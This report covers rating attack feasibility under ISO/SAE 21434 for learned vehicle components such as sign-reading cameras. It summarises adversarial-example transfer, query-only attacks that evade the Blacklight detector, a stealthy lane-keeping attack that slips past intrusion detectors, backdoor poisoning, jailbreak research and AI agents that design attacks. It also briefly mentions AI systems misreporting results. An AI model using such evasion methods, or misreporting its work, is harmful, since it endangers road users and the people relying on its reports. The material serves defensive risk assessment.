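*In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, by Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, reports an earlier study of Annex G which found that the three methods are neither equivalent nor interchangeable, so organisations could make misinformed decisions. *A Comparative Analysis of UNECE WP.29 R155 and ISO/SAE 21434*, by the same three researchers, cites an analysis in which Powley calls for more robust feasibility assessments. It adds that neither the standard nor the UN regulation sets thresholds for treating a risk.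 Two carmakers can therefore differ both in how they rate an attack and in how they treat the resulting risk.

Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), who assess other companies' TARAs, also write in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* that the approaches would hardly ever produce identical ratings. They expect CVSS to differ from attack potential because its inputs come from IT security, and the attack-vector approach to differ more because it considers only distance. They did not measure either difference, but they did measure how well attack potential agrees with HEAVENS, an older automotive method that uses the same factors except elapsed time. The ratings matched in 189 of 256 combinations and were never more than one level apart. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because they calculated elapsed time from the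 other four factors instead of letting it vary. It still suggests that methods agree when they share inputs, which the three approaches in Annex G mostly don't.

The Taiwanese guideline uses different approaches for two similar attacks and rates them two levels apart, without discussing the difference. In the first, the attacker breaks into the navigation unit over the cellular connection to forge a headlamp message. The guideline uses the attack-vector approach and rates this path high. In the second, the attacker breaks in the same way to flood the car's internal network, and the guideline uses the attack-potential approach. This path needs multiple experts (8), confidential information (7), specialised equipment (4) and up to a week (1), for a total of 20 and a low rating. The attacks differ in their last steps, but probably not by enough to explain two levels. The quicker attack-vector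 approach gives the higher rating here, so it does not always err in the same direction.

### When a quick approach is enough

Of the three approaches, only attack potential counts the attacker's effort directly, and it should be the default for attacks through sensors. It is also the easiest to get wrong. Breier and Hou rate an electromagnetic pulse attack that disrupts a control unit's check of its own software. They give it 27 points for its inventor and 11, 15 or 21 for someone repeating it with different degrees of access, so one attack on one chip receives all four feasibility ratings. The analyst has to assume how long an attack takes and what equipment it needs, because an architecture diagram shows neither. An analyst who enters "very low" is claiming that the product resists the attack, even if no one has tested it.

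CVSS needs fewer assumptions, and vulnerability databases already use it, which Röttgermann and colleagues see as its main advantage. It also suits automation. In *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022), Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues use it in a tool that searches a model of the vehicle for chains of weaknesses. They say a vehicle has 140 to 200 control units, too many for a panel of experts to discuss every attack path. They also warn that a rating may be inaccurate if it ignores the path as a whole. This is a risk with CVSS because its metrics describe a single vulnerability.

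The attack-vector approach needs almost no information. TTVMA recommends it for the concept phase, when the design is too vague to identify specific attack paths, and suggests moving to attack potential or CVSS as details become available. This is sensible for network interfaces. For a camera, however, a "very low" feasibility rating in the concept phase removes the reason to add a map or a second type of sensor to check the sign reader, at the stage when adding one is cheapest.

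A quick approach is enough if the attack arrives through an ordinary network interface and the team only needs to decide what to examine first. It is also enough if the harm is negligible, because a better feasibility rating would hardly change the decision. It is not enough to justify dismissing an attack that could injure someone, especially one that reaches the model through light or sound.

Teams short of time can use a different shortcut, from Breier and Hou, that requires no points. The team compares two attack paths on the five attack-potential factors. If one path is no harder than the other on any factor and can cause at least the same damage, the team can deal with it first and leave the other unrated until then, because the easiest path sets the threat scenario's rating. For example, a team would deal with an attack that uses a ready-made patch before rating one in which the attacker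 extracts the model from the camera's chip to design a new patch for the same sign.

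## Rating knowledge of the target when attacks transfer or need only queries

The ISO/SAE 21434 table gives an attack 11 points for knowledge if it needs strictly confidential information and none if it needs only public information. These points are fair if the attacker cannot succeed without the information. For example, an attacker needs the exact key to forge a signed message. But an attacker targeting a learned model may do about as well with a roughly similar model, or with enough answers from the real one, as with the design files.

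*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) divides an attacker's knowledge of a model into five parts: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm, the parameters and the feedback the model gives. A developer can guard the first four closely and still give feedback to every customer. The knowledge levels in ISO/SAE 21434 reflect how well the developer guards information, so the analyst has to check separately whether the attack needs that information.

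### How a surrogate replaces inside knowledge

A white-box attack calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats, keeping the total change within a set limit. If the target's parameters are secret, the attacker can calculate the gradient on a surrogate model instead. The attacker can download a surrogate or train one on the target's answers to chosen inputs. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) calls the second method model stealing.

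The transfer success rate is the share of surrogate-made images that the target misclassifies. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured it with 1,000 photographs and one public surrogate, ResNet-50. Each colour value could change by up to 16 steps on a scale of 255. The basic procedure fooled the surrogate 99.6 percent of the time but seven other undefended models only 7.5 to 36.5 percent of the time, because its changes fitted the surrogate too closely. The best attack, which calculates gradients over many randomly altered versions of the image and surrogate, fooled the same seven models 90.6 to 98.8 percent of the time.

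These rates count any wrong answer, but someone who alters a 30 speed limit sign wants the car to read 80, not 20. Attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer are called targeted, and they transfer less well. Wang and colleagues tested nine targeted attacks that transform images. The one with the best average succeeded 41.5 to 93.6 percent of the time on the undefended models, but less than 3 percent of the time against four of the five defences. Another attack reached 36 to 49 percent against those four.

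In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks on 181 models, with a stricter limit of 4 steps for photographs. Averaged over the attacks, the error rate of undefended photograph classifiers rose from 24 to 57 percent. The error rate of defended classifiers rose from 28.3 to only 30.0 percent when the surrogate was undefended, and to between 31.8 and 32.7 percent when it was defended.

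A transfer success rate means little unless it is reported with the surrogate model, the limit on changes to the input, the attacker's goal and the target's defences. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the usual test, which uses a single undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate, can overestimate genuine transfer. Its tests use only images that every model classified correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes do not count as successful attacks.

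Fenaux and colleagues also calculated how much an attacker gains from knowing whether the target has a defence. The gain was between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and zero in the other seven. This supports their conclusion that openness can harm security, but a gain this small hardly justifies even the 3 points for restricted information. An attacker can also download both ordinary surrogates and surrogates trained to resist attacks, and try each. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that the resistant surrogates transfer better across the board, while Fenaux and colleagues found them much worse against undefended targets. *Defense That Attacks* allowed changes four times as large, which may explain some of the disagreement.

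### How queries replace gradients

Suppose an attacker can see only the model's final answer for each image. The attacker chooses a pattern that makes some pixels brighter and others darker, and increases its strength until the answer changes. The attacker then reverses the pattern in one block of pixels, keeps the reversal only if the answer now changes at a lower strength, and continues with smaller and smaller blocks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, prove that this kind of search approximates the gradient's direction for each pixel, given enough queries.

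The query budget is the number of inputs an attacker may submit for one adversarial example before the attempt counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues improved the search by choosing a better starting pattern and better blocks. They tested it on 200 photographs with an undefended ResNet-50 as the target, allowing changes of up to 5 percent of the brightness range and counting any wrong answer as a success:

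| Query budget | Strongest earlier attack | Liu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 66% |
| 500 | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% | 97.5% |

About half the attempts succeeded within 1,000 queries against a model trained to resist attacks. Between 75 and 100 percent succeeded against four commercial image-labelling services, and the successful ones took about 20 queries on average. Liu and colleagues also tested Blacklight, a defence that flags series of suspiciously similar queries. It detected nearly all the earlier attacks, but none of theirs once they added random noise to the queries. The noisy version still succeeded 41 to 43 percent of the time when limited to 100 queries.

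Attackers can combine transfer with queries. The method in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate's gradients to guide the search and needs fewer queries than 11 other methods. Liu and colleagues caution that a surrogate helps considerably less if its architecture differs from the target's.

All of these attacks submit image files, but an attacker with a camera from a scrapyard has to show it images on a screen. If each query takes ten seconds, 1,000 queries take less than three hours, which scores 0 points for elapsed time. If reflections and a targeted goal make the attack ten times as long, it takes about 28 hours and scores 1 point. An attack that required the secret parameters would have scored 7 or 11 points for knowledge of the target.

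### The lane-keeping study

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of attackers with and without design data. In its simulation, a small electric vehicle with a lane-keeping controller drives at 20 km/h. The attacker can read the car's internal network and falsify one signal, the measured distance from the lane centre. The target is an ordinary controller, but the attacker must also evade five learned intrusion detectors that monitor the network.

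The attacker without design data first records normal traffic. From this recording, the attacker fits a linear model that predicts the next distance from the previous 40 distances, steering commands and turning rates. The model is in effect a surrogate for the car. The attacker also notes τ, the prediction error that normal traffic exceeds only 1 percent of the time. During the attack, the car receives this value in place of the true distance:

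false distance = predicted distance ± 8τ × ramp

The ramp rises from 0 to 1. With τ at about 0.139 metres, the false value ends up about 1.1 metres from the prediction. Because the shift is gradual, the car's state estimator treats it as real movement. The controller then steers to correct an error that does not exist, and the car leaves its lane while the reported position looks normal.

The attacker with design data does the same, but uses the real vehicle equations and the estimator's settings to predict the distance. Both attackers pushed the car about 1.25 metres off course, and 0.9 metres is enough to leave the lane. (One table in the paper gives 1.27 metres for the attacker without design data.) Out of 9.6 seconds of attack, the car was outside its lane for 9.21 seconds when the attacker lacked design data and 9.20 seconds when the attacker had it.

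The researchers set each detector to raise false alarms on 1 percent of normal samples. The five detectors raised alarms on 1.6 to 2.4 percent of samples during the attack without design data, and on 1.5 to 2.2 percent during the attack with design data. When the researchers sent random values instead, the detectors raised alarms on at least 98.7 percent.

ud din and Ahmed score the two attackers as follows:

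| Factor | Recorded traffic only | Design data |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 week: 1 | up to 1 month: 4 |
| Expertise | proficient: 3 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | public: 0 | confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **21** |
| **Attack feasibility** | **high** | **low** |

Only 7 of the 13 points come from knowledge. If the attacker without design data also needed expert skill and a month, the total would be 14 and the rating would be medium. The high rating therefore depends partly on the researchers' judgement that fitting a standard statistical model takes less time and skill. That judgement seems reasonable, but they did not test it with anyone of moderate skill.

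The window of opportunity is also debatable, since the attacker needs a position on the network between the sensor and the controller. If the attacker is a stranger with only minutes or hours at the car, the window is rated difficult, and the totals become 14 (medium) and 27 (very low). The ratings are lower, but still two levels apart.

The study took place entirely in simulation, with three runs that differed only in their random noise. The simulated car follows linear equations, which suits a linear prediction model, and the attack assumes that the car behaves as it did in the recording. The study shows that keeping design data secret does not necessarily protect a controller of this kind, but not how often the attack would work in a production car.

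### What buying one unit changes

An attacker who buys a unit has a private copy of the target. In Breier and Hou's method, this "donor unit" gives the attacker an unlimited window of opportunity for anything that is identical in every unit. That includes a sign-reading model, which is normally the same in every car with the same software version, but not a cryptographic key that is unique to each car.

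An attacker can query the unit as often as they like and may also be able to extract the model itself. Breier and Hou give reading out a unit's memory through an open debug port a reference rating of only 4 points in total, even for the first person to do it. They also cite research in which measurements of a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions revealed a model's parameters. A manufacturer that has never checked its debug ports therefore has little reason to rate the parameters in its cameras as strictly confidential.

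The scrapyard attacker's earlier score of 17 included 3 points for needing a supplier's document. If experiments on the camera make the document unnecessary, the total falls to 14 and feasibility stays medium. If the analyst had classed the document as strictly confidential, the total would fall from 25 to 14 and feasibility would rise from very low to medium.

Buying a unit makes preparation easier, but the attacker still has to reach the road sign or the victim's car, so the window of opportunity for the whole path is not necessarily unlimited. The attacker also can't learn anything from the unit about software that runs only on the manufacturer's servers.

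### When secrecy still earns points

Points for knowledge of the target are most justified when the attacker cannot get a copy of the product, as with an inspection system built for a single factory. The attacker cannot practise on the target or check beforehand which images made with a surrogate model will work, so a low transfer success rate is a real obstacle. An attacker with a copy could make a hundred candidate images, test them, and keep the two that work.

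An unusual architecture helps in the same situation. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) compares a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small neighbouring patches of the image, with a transformer, which relates distant patches from the start. Images made on the convolutional network fooled the transformer much less often than images made on the transformer fooled the convolutional network. But the best attack that Wang and colleagues tested used images made on a convolutional network to fool a transformer, with 90.6 percent success, so an uncommon architecture alone does not justify points.

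Similarly, an attacker may not know how a camera crops, compresses or cleans up an image before the model receives it. When Wang and colleagues put a cleaning step in front of a model, the basic attack succeeded 8.7 percent of the time and the best one 88.9 percent. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) warns that fixed defences can create a false sense of security, because an attacker who learns about them can adapt. A query-only attacker may not need to learn about the preprocessing, since every answer already reflects it.

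Sensor fusion, which combines several sensors or data sources, can make a camera on a test bench a poor substitute for the complete car. If the car also checks speed limits against a stored map, the attacker has to know which source takes priority when they disagree. This knowledge should add points to the rating only if the attacker could not get it by testing a complete car. The lane-keeping study does not show how much fusion helps, because its detectors compared three signals from one network message and had no independent camera or map to check them against.

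Fenaux and colleagues expect limits on the number of queries to stop most query-only attacks. Such limits are practical for an online service but not for a car's camera, which has to process every frame. Even for an online service, the limit would have to be very low, as the 20-query attacks on commercial services show. Where a limit works, it makes inside knowledge more valuable, because the attacker can no longer use queries instead.

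### A rule for choosing the level

Breier and Hou rate knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information that a donor unit cannot reveal. They wrote this rule for hardware attacks, but it suits learned models equally well. To apply it, the analyst lists the information that the attack path uses and asks whether a surrogate, queries or a bought unit could replace each item. The evidence then comes from a test in which the testers start with only public information and, if outsiders can buy the product, one unit. They try a query-only attack and several surrogates, including a defended one, and aim for the misreading that would cause the harm.

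| Evidence | Knowledge of the target |
|---|---|
| Nobody has run the test, or the testers succeed without inside information | public: 0 |
| They succeed only with information that partners share under non-disclosure agreements | restricted: 3 |
| They succeed only with information that the developer shares between particular teams and closes to everyone else | confidential: 7 |
| They succeed only with information that a few individuals know, under strict need-to-know control | strictly confidential: 11 |

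If the attack needs several secrets, the analyst uses the highest level among them and does not add the levels together. A confidentiality stamp or a description of the design doesn't show that the attacker needs the information, so neither is enough evidence. If the testers fail even with all the documents, the analyst rates the obstacle under a factor other than knowledge.

An analyst could still count one obstacle twice, under both knowledge of the target and window of opportunity. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) lists the access and the knowledge that each attack requires in separate columns, which is a useful practice. An obstacle belongs under knowledge if only giving the attacker the design files would remove it, and under window of opportunity if only unlimited access to the product would.

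Sometimes an attacker needs either knowledge of the target or access to it, but not both. Suppose a proficient attacker wants to put a patch on a road sign but does not know how the camera preprocesses images. An analyst might give 7 points because the preprocessing is confidential and 10 because the attacker has no time with the victim's camera to work it out. With 3 points for expertise and 1 for a week's work, the total is 21 and feasibility is low. But the 7 and the 10 are both for the same missing information, and the attacker needs only one way to get it.

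The analyst should therefore score the two routes separately. With the design files, the attacker needs a week (1), proficient skill (3), confidential information (7) and moderate access to the sign (4), for a total of 15, or medium feasibility. With a bought camera, the attacker needs perhaps a month (4), the same skill (3), no inside information (0) and the same access to the sign (4), for a total of 11, or high feasibility.

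## Rating expertise, time and equipment when attack tools are public

A method that took researchers months to develop can be run with a single command once someone adds it to a free software library. The Common Criteria (2022) manual warns that attack tools on the internet can substantially increase what an attacker can do. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), which covers products such as tachographs and smart meters, notes that unskilled attackers usually get little out of advanced equipment unless someone has made an easy tool and distributed it freely. Adversarial machine learning has many such tools, so the analyst must estimate how much skill, time and equipment an attack still requires once the attacker has installed one.

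### What the toolkits automate

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Foolbox are free Python libraries of attacks on learned models. The user loads a model and some images, picks an attack by name and sets a few parameters, such as the largest permitted change to a pixel. The library then calculates the gradients and alters the images. ART also includes poisoning attacks. HackAgent, a toolkit for attacking language models, instead directs one language model to attack another by a chosen method and scores the replies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used it to test two commercial models.

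The attacker still needs a model to load, which for a closed product means a surrogate or a model extracted from a bought unit. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AttackPilot* that even someone with working attack code must choose a suitable dataset, model architecture and training settings, and then interpret the results. The attacker must also adapt the attack to the product, whose camera may crop or compress each image before the model receives it. The library outputs an image file, so someone has to print it and place it in front of the camera. An attack that succeeds in the library has been shown to work only on the loaded model, so the attacker must also confirm that it works on the product.

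The libraries also vary in quality. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each attack by how close it came to the best result among those tested. On one set of small photographs, the same attack scored 90.9 percent in the AdvLib library and 26 percent in ART. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts. Some other implementations crashed. A test team that tries only ART may therefore conclude that an attack needs an expert when a different free library would have been enough.

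Code that nobody updates eventually stops working with newer machine learning software, so at the time of the rating the analyst should check each toolkit's latest release and the software versions it supports. But an abandoned toolkit doesn't justify extra points by itself, because an attacker can often install the older software it needs.

### A 17-minute attack on a sign classifier

In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) made an early attempt to measure an attacker's effort. They trained a small network on German road signs and used ART to run a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning in which a pattern in the training images later triggers a wrong answer. Training and attack together took 1,037 seconds, or about 17 minutes, on a computer with a consumer graphics card. Accuracy fell from 94 percent with the original dataset to 6 percent with the poisoned one.

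The conditions favoured the attacker. Schröder and Breier poisoned half the training set and deliberately left out defences to find the greatest damage for the least effort. An outsider who slips a few pictures into a manufacturer's dataset has far less control.

The computation took only 17 minutes, so it is not what makes this attack slow. That figure doesn't justify giving elapsed time 0 points, because it excludes the time the researchers spent choosing the attack and writing the code, and nobody had to get the images into someone else's dataset. ENISA counts any difficulty in turning a laboratory result into a useful attack as part of the effort of creating the attack.

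Schröder and Breier also list 21 steps the attacker has to complete, but do not time them. If each step took a person half a working day, the work would take about two weeks and score 4 points. The measured time is therefore a lower limit for one part of the job. Schröder and Breier conclude that no single value can express an attacker's effort.

### AI systems that develop attacks

Since 2025, several groups have measured how much of the remaining work AI agents can do. An agent here is a language model that writes and runs code, then uses the results to choose its next step.

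*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 75 image classifiers with defences against adversarial examples. 51 came from published research code and 24 from a course whose teachers had rewritten defences to make them easy to analyse. An AI agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images within a set limit. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half.

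The agent followed the same steps as a human expert. It had to run the defended model, make it possible to calculate gradients through the defence, try a single gradient step, and extend that into a repeated attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that did best on research code, it completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22 and the last for 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it tried an attack, while it was still converting the existing code. The cost ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model.

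In the version published later that year, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4, a newer model, broke 30 percent of the research defences and 79 percent of the course exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke 13 percent and 75 percent. The two models scored almost the same on the exercises, so exercises are a poor guide to attacks on real code. A combination of agents broke 37 percent of the research defences. AI models have improved greatly since then, so these rates are best treated as a minimum for a current attacker.

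The AI agents in *Claudini* (2026) designed new algorithms for attacking language models. They started with 33 published algorithms and a program that scored each new version using a fixed amount of computing, then proposed, tested and revised versions without human help. Their best algorithm succeeded in every test against a large model trained to resist injected instructions, although they had developed it entirely on other models. The best earlier algorithm succeeded in 82 percent of tests after automatic tuning.

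This is strong evidence that AI systems can improve on published attacks, but the attacks need white-box access. Most of the progress came from recombining existing ideas, and the agents did much worse when they started with one published algorithm instead of 33. An attacker can download all 33, so this reliance on published work is less of a limit than it seems.

Wu and colleagues built an agent for people with no expertise in attacks. The user describes an online service and provides access to it, and the agent tries to copy the service's model or extract information about its training data. Using GPT-4o, the agent completed every applicable attack on 20 test services, at an average cost of $0.63 per run. Its copied models were slightly more accurate than those a human expert made with a standard toolkit. A general-purpose agent in the same environment completed only 26.3 percent.

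Much of the difference came from step-by-step guidance that Wu and colleagues wrote into their agent. They also supplied attack scripts and datasets that closely matched the targets. The experiment shows how far a layman can get with a tool that experts have prepared for the job. Stolen copies are useful as surrogates, but the experiment did not include fooling a camera.

### Running a known attack and adapting one

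*PIPETTE* (2026) separates adaptive attackers who know the defence and design around it from those who refine an attack by trying it repeatedly. Software can already refine attacks this way fairly well. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, an AI attacker faced language-model defenders in 21 scenarios. Its first attempts succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time, but its success rate rose to between 8.3 and 19.0 percent when it could react to the replies over 15 rounds. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which summarises the HackAgent tests, also found that attacks refined through repeated attempts accounted for most of the remaining successes, while fixed disguises hardly worked any more.

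Running a public attack tool takes little skill if the target will respond to many attempts. Designing an attack that gets around a defence takes more, and the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* often failed before reaching that step. In half of its 40 failures on research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get the defended model to run in the required form. An analyst should therefore not rate the expertise needed to attack a defended product by a toolkit's success against an undefended model.

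The expertise points in the ISO/SAE table are for skill that the attacker has to bring or hire. If anyone can buy an expert-level AI system's help for a few dollars, a layman who uses it should be rated only on the skill they still need. Rating the layman as an expert would add 6 points, so the attack would appear less feasible because better tools exist.

The usual definitions of expertise don't settle how much an attacker needs when the tools are public. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), which adapts ISO/SAE 21434 to AI assistants, describes a layman as having a minor understanding of computers, a proficient attacker as having bachelor's-level computing skills and an expert as having doctoral-level skills in AI. None of these descriptions mentions the attacker's tools. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), human experts can take a high-level instruction,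 decide on a course of action and carry it out with few errors. The agents in *Claudini* come close to this, but somebody had to set up their experiment and decide what counted as success.

Proficient (3 points) seems the best default for a layman with an AI system. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and attacks on critical infrastructure, finds that AI reduces the expertise attackers need, but that they still need validation, operational judgement and access to the target. Someone with no relevant knowledge may not notice that an adversarial patch works only on the surrogate model, or that the AI system has misreported its results.

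The expertise rating should fall to layman (0) if people without training have successfully attacked the product using a publicly available AI system, or if the attack only involves copying a finished pattern. It should stay at expert (6) if the attack must get around a defence in the product, and proficient testers with current AI systems have seriously tried and failed. Without such a test, "expert" is a guess about what AI systems can't do, which can quickly go out of date.

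Rating the attacker as proficient rather than as a layman adds only 3 points. This changes the feasibility rating only if the total with a proficient attacker is 14 to 16, 20 to 22 or 25 to 27. Otherwise, the team doesn't need to spend long on the choice.

### What a public tool does to the total

Publication lowers time and expertise together, as Breier and Hou note for hardware attacks. Suppose that an attack on a learned model used to need an expert (6 points) for a month (4), and that a toolkit now lets a proficient attacker (3) do it in a week (1). The two factors together drop from 10 points to 4. The effect on feasibility depends on the points for knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment:

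| Points for the other three factors | Expert, one month | Proficient, one week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 10 to 13: high | 4 to 7: high |
| 4 to 9 | 14 to 19: medium | 8 to 13: high |
| 10 to 14 | 20 to 24: low | 14 to 18: medium |
| 15 | 25: very low | 19: medium |
| 16 to 20 | 26 to 30: very low | 20 to 24: low |
| 21 to 30 | 31 to 40: very low | 25 to 34: very low |

Many attacks on learned models need only public information and standard equipment, so whether the toolkit changes the feasibility rating depends on the window of opportunity. If access is unlimited or easy, feasibility is already high without the toolkit, and the rating stays the same. With moderate access, such as when placing a patch on a public road sign, the toolkit lowers the total score from 14 to 8 and raises feasibility from medium to high. With difficult access, the score falls from 20 to 14 and feasibility rises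 from low to medium.

The original attack time matters more than the amount of time saved. If the expert had needed five weeks instead of a month, elapsed time would have scored 17, and the total for the road sign would fall from 27 to 8, changing its feasibility rating from very low to high. An analyst who is unsure whether an attack takes four weeks or five should settle that before arguing about expertise.

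### Rented computing power

ENISA gives rented equipment the same level as bought equipment, except that bespoke equipment may count as specialised if an attacker can rent it. It classes an ordinary PC as standard. For learned models, a sensible rule is to rate a consumer graphics card, or a few cloud machines that anyone can hire with a payment card, as standard (0 points). A cluster that costs too much for most attackers, or that providers rent only to vetted customers, would count as specialised (4). Bespoke (7) would apply only to computing that outsiders can't rent at all.

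Renting graphics cards also shortens the work, so the analyst has to rate time and equipment for the same plan. Suppose a proficient attacker (3) with moderate access (4) needs 60 days on one card to find a patch that works. Elapsed time scores 17, which brings the total to 24, so feasibility is low. Twenty rented cards could finish in three days, which scores 1. Even if the analyst rates them as specialised equipment, the total is 12 and feasibility is high. The attacker will choose the second plan, so the analyst uses its rating.

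Renting more computing power saves time only on calculations that can run in parallel. A camera on a test bench processes one image at a time, and rented computing power does not make it faster, so the attacker would have to buy more cameras to speed up the tests.

ENISA converts unattended computing time to working time by dividing it by three, because a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person works eight. A 24-hour run therefore counts as one working day. Computing will seldom be the main obstacle. Meyers (2025) found in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the task.

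### Tools that do not fit the target

None of the models Carlini and colleagues tested in their first version broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of a machine learning library. The agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. *Auto-ART* (2026) likewise attributes the gap between exercises and real code to complex libraries, software versions and dependence on a particular environment. Product software has plenty of all three, but although an old library inconveniences an attacker, it isn't a security measure.

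If a tool exists but doesn't suit the target, the analyst should rate the work of adapting it. ENISA treats simple attack scripts as standard equipment and the development of more extensive ones as specialised equipment. An analyst who gives points for the programmer's expertise and time, and then 4 more for the finished script as specialised equipment, counts the same work twice. The rating is clearer if the analyst uses expertise and time for software the attacker writes, and equipment for software the attacker has to obtain from someone who restricts access.

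Suppose a sign-reading camera stores its model in the chip maker's own file format, which no toolkit can load. An expert (6) could write a converter in a month (4), and with moderate access to the sign (4) the total is 14, or medium feasibility. But a proficient attacker (3) could spend a week (1) attacking a surrogate model with an unmodified toolkit, then try the resulting patches with the same access to the sign (4). That totals 8, or high feasibility. The medium rating is justified only if tests show that patches from surrogates fail on the camera, and it no longer holds once somebody publishes the converter.

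## Rating window of opportunity and testing laboratory results against the field

Window of opportunity covers the access, time and number of tries an attacker needs. For an attack on a control unit, this mostly means time with the car. For an attack on a camera, the attacker needs access to something the camera will see, and the car may be miles away at the time. Researchers can learn little about this factor from laboratory tests, because they can put an adversarial patch wherever they like and photograph it as often as they want.

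### What the attacker has to arrange

The attacker has to reach the site and leave an object there that nobody removes. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Outline of Deception* that physical attacks often need this preparation, so the patch stays in view of road users for a long time. Patches usually cover the digits or arrows on a sign, which is where drivers look. Projector and laser attacks leave no trace, but they need costly equipment and suitable lighting.

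The patch then has to work while the car is moving. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 50 metres to a sign in 3.6 seconds. A camera that takes 20 pictures a second records 72 in that time, each from a different distance and a slightly different angle. Attackers prepare by randomly varying the brightness, position and contrast of the image while they calculate the patch, and they keep a pattern that works on average. That work belongs under elapsed time and expertise, and only conditions the attacker has to wait for, such as low evening sun, belong under window of opportunity.

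An attacker who wants to harm one particular driver may get only one try, while one who is willing to harm any driver gets a new try with every passing car. The attacker can also rehearse. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. According to Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the researchers tried out their altered speed limit signs on a television before the drive-by test.

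Breier and Hou's examples for the four levels are about access to a control unit. An equivalent for cameras could look like this:

| Window of opportunity | Attack on a camera |
|---|---|
| Unlimited: 0 | The attacker controls the place and can watch the result and change the object, as with a rented advertising screen |
| Easy: 1 | Anyone can reach the place at certain times, and the object does not look out of place there |
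| Moderate: 4 | The attacker needs a few minutes unobserved and the object has to stay up for a while, but any passing car will do |
| Difficult: 10 | The attack has to work on one particular car, in a guarded place or in light that lasts only briefly |

### Tests on four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie et al., 2024; presented at NDSS 2025) reports the first large test of such attacks on commercial cars. Of six earlier studies that used printed patches or posters, only two tested a commercial car, and each used a single car model.

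The researchers borrowed or rented four cars. They don't identify the cars, but say that all four are among the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They rebuilt three published hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a system from detecting a sign at all. They designed each attack on two surrogate models, the widely used object detectors YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which makes six attacks per sign.

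The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car approached a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph (8 km/h), three times for each attack. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

| Car | Sign | Remembers a sign it no longer sees | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | stop | no | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | stop | yes | 2 of 6 |
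| C2 | speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.7 percent), whereas the original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6 percent for the same attacks between research models. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate (89.8 percent) fooled none of the cars, while the one with the lowest (18.9 percent) fooled C2 every time when the researchers designed it on Faster R-CNN.

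Every combination either succeeded all three times or failed all three times, so the 6.7 percent is not the chance that an attack works on a given car. The relevant result for the maker of C2 is that two published attacks reliably hide a stop sign from the car, and an attacker who buys a C2 can find out which two. For the other cars, the test gives some reason to think that these attacks need more work, though three runs per attack is few. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car from all five brands, including models they never tested.

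### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking drops an object it no longer detects within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

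With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach, because a single detection is enough to defeat it. An appearing attack, which makes the car see a sign that isn't there, has to work only once. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in each stretch with probability x. The chances of overall success are:

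hiding: xᵐ

appearing: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

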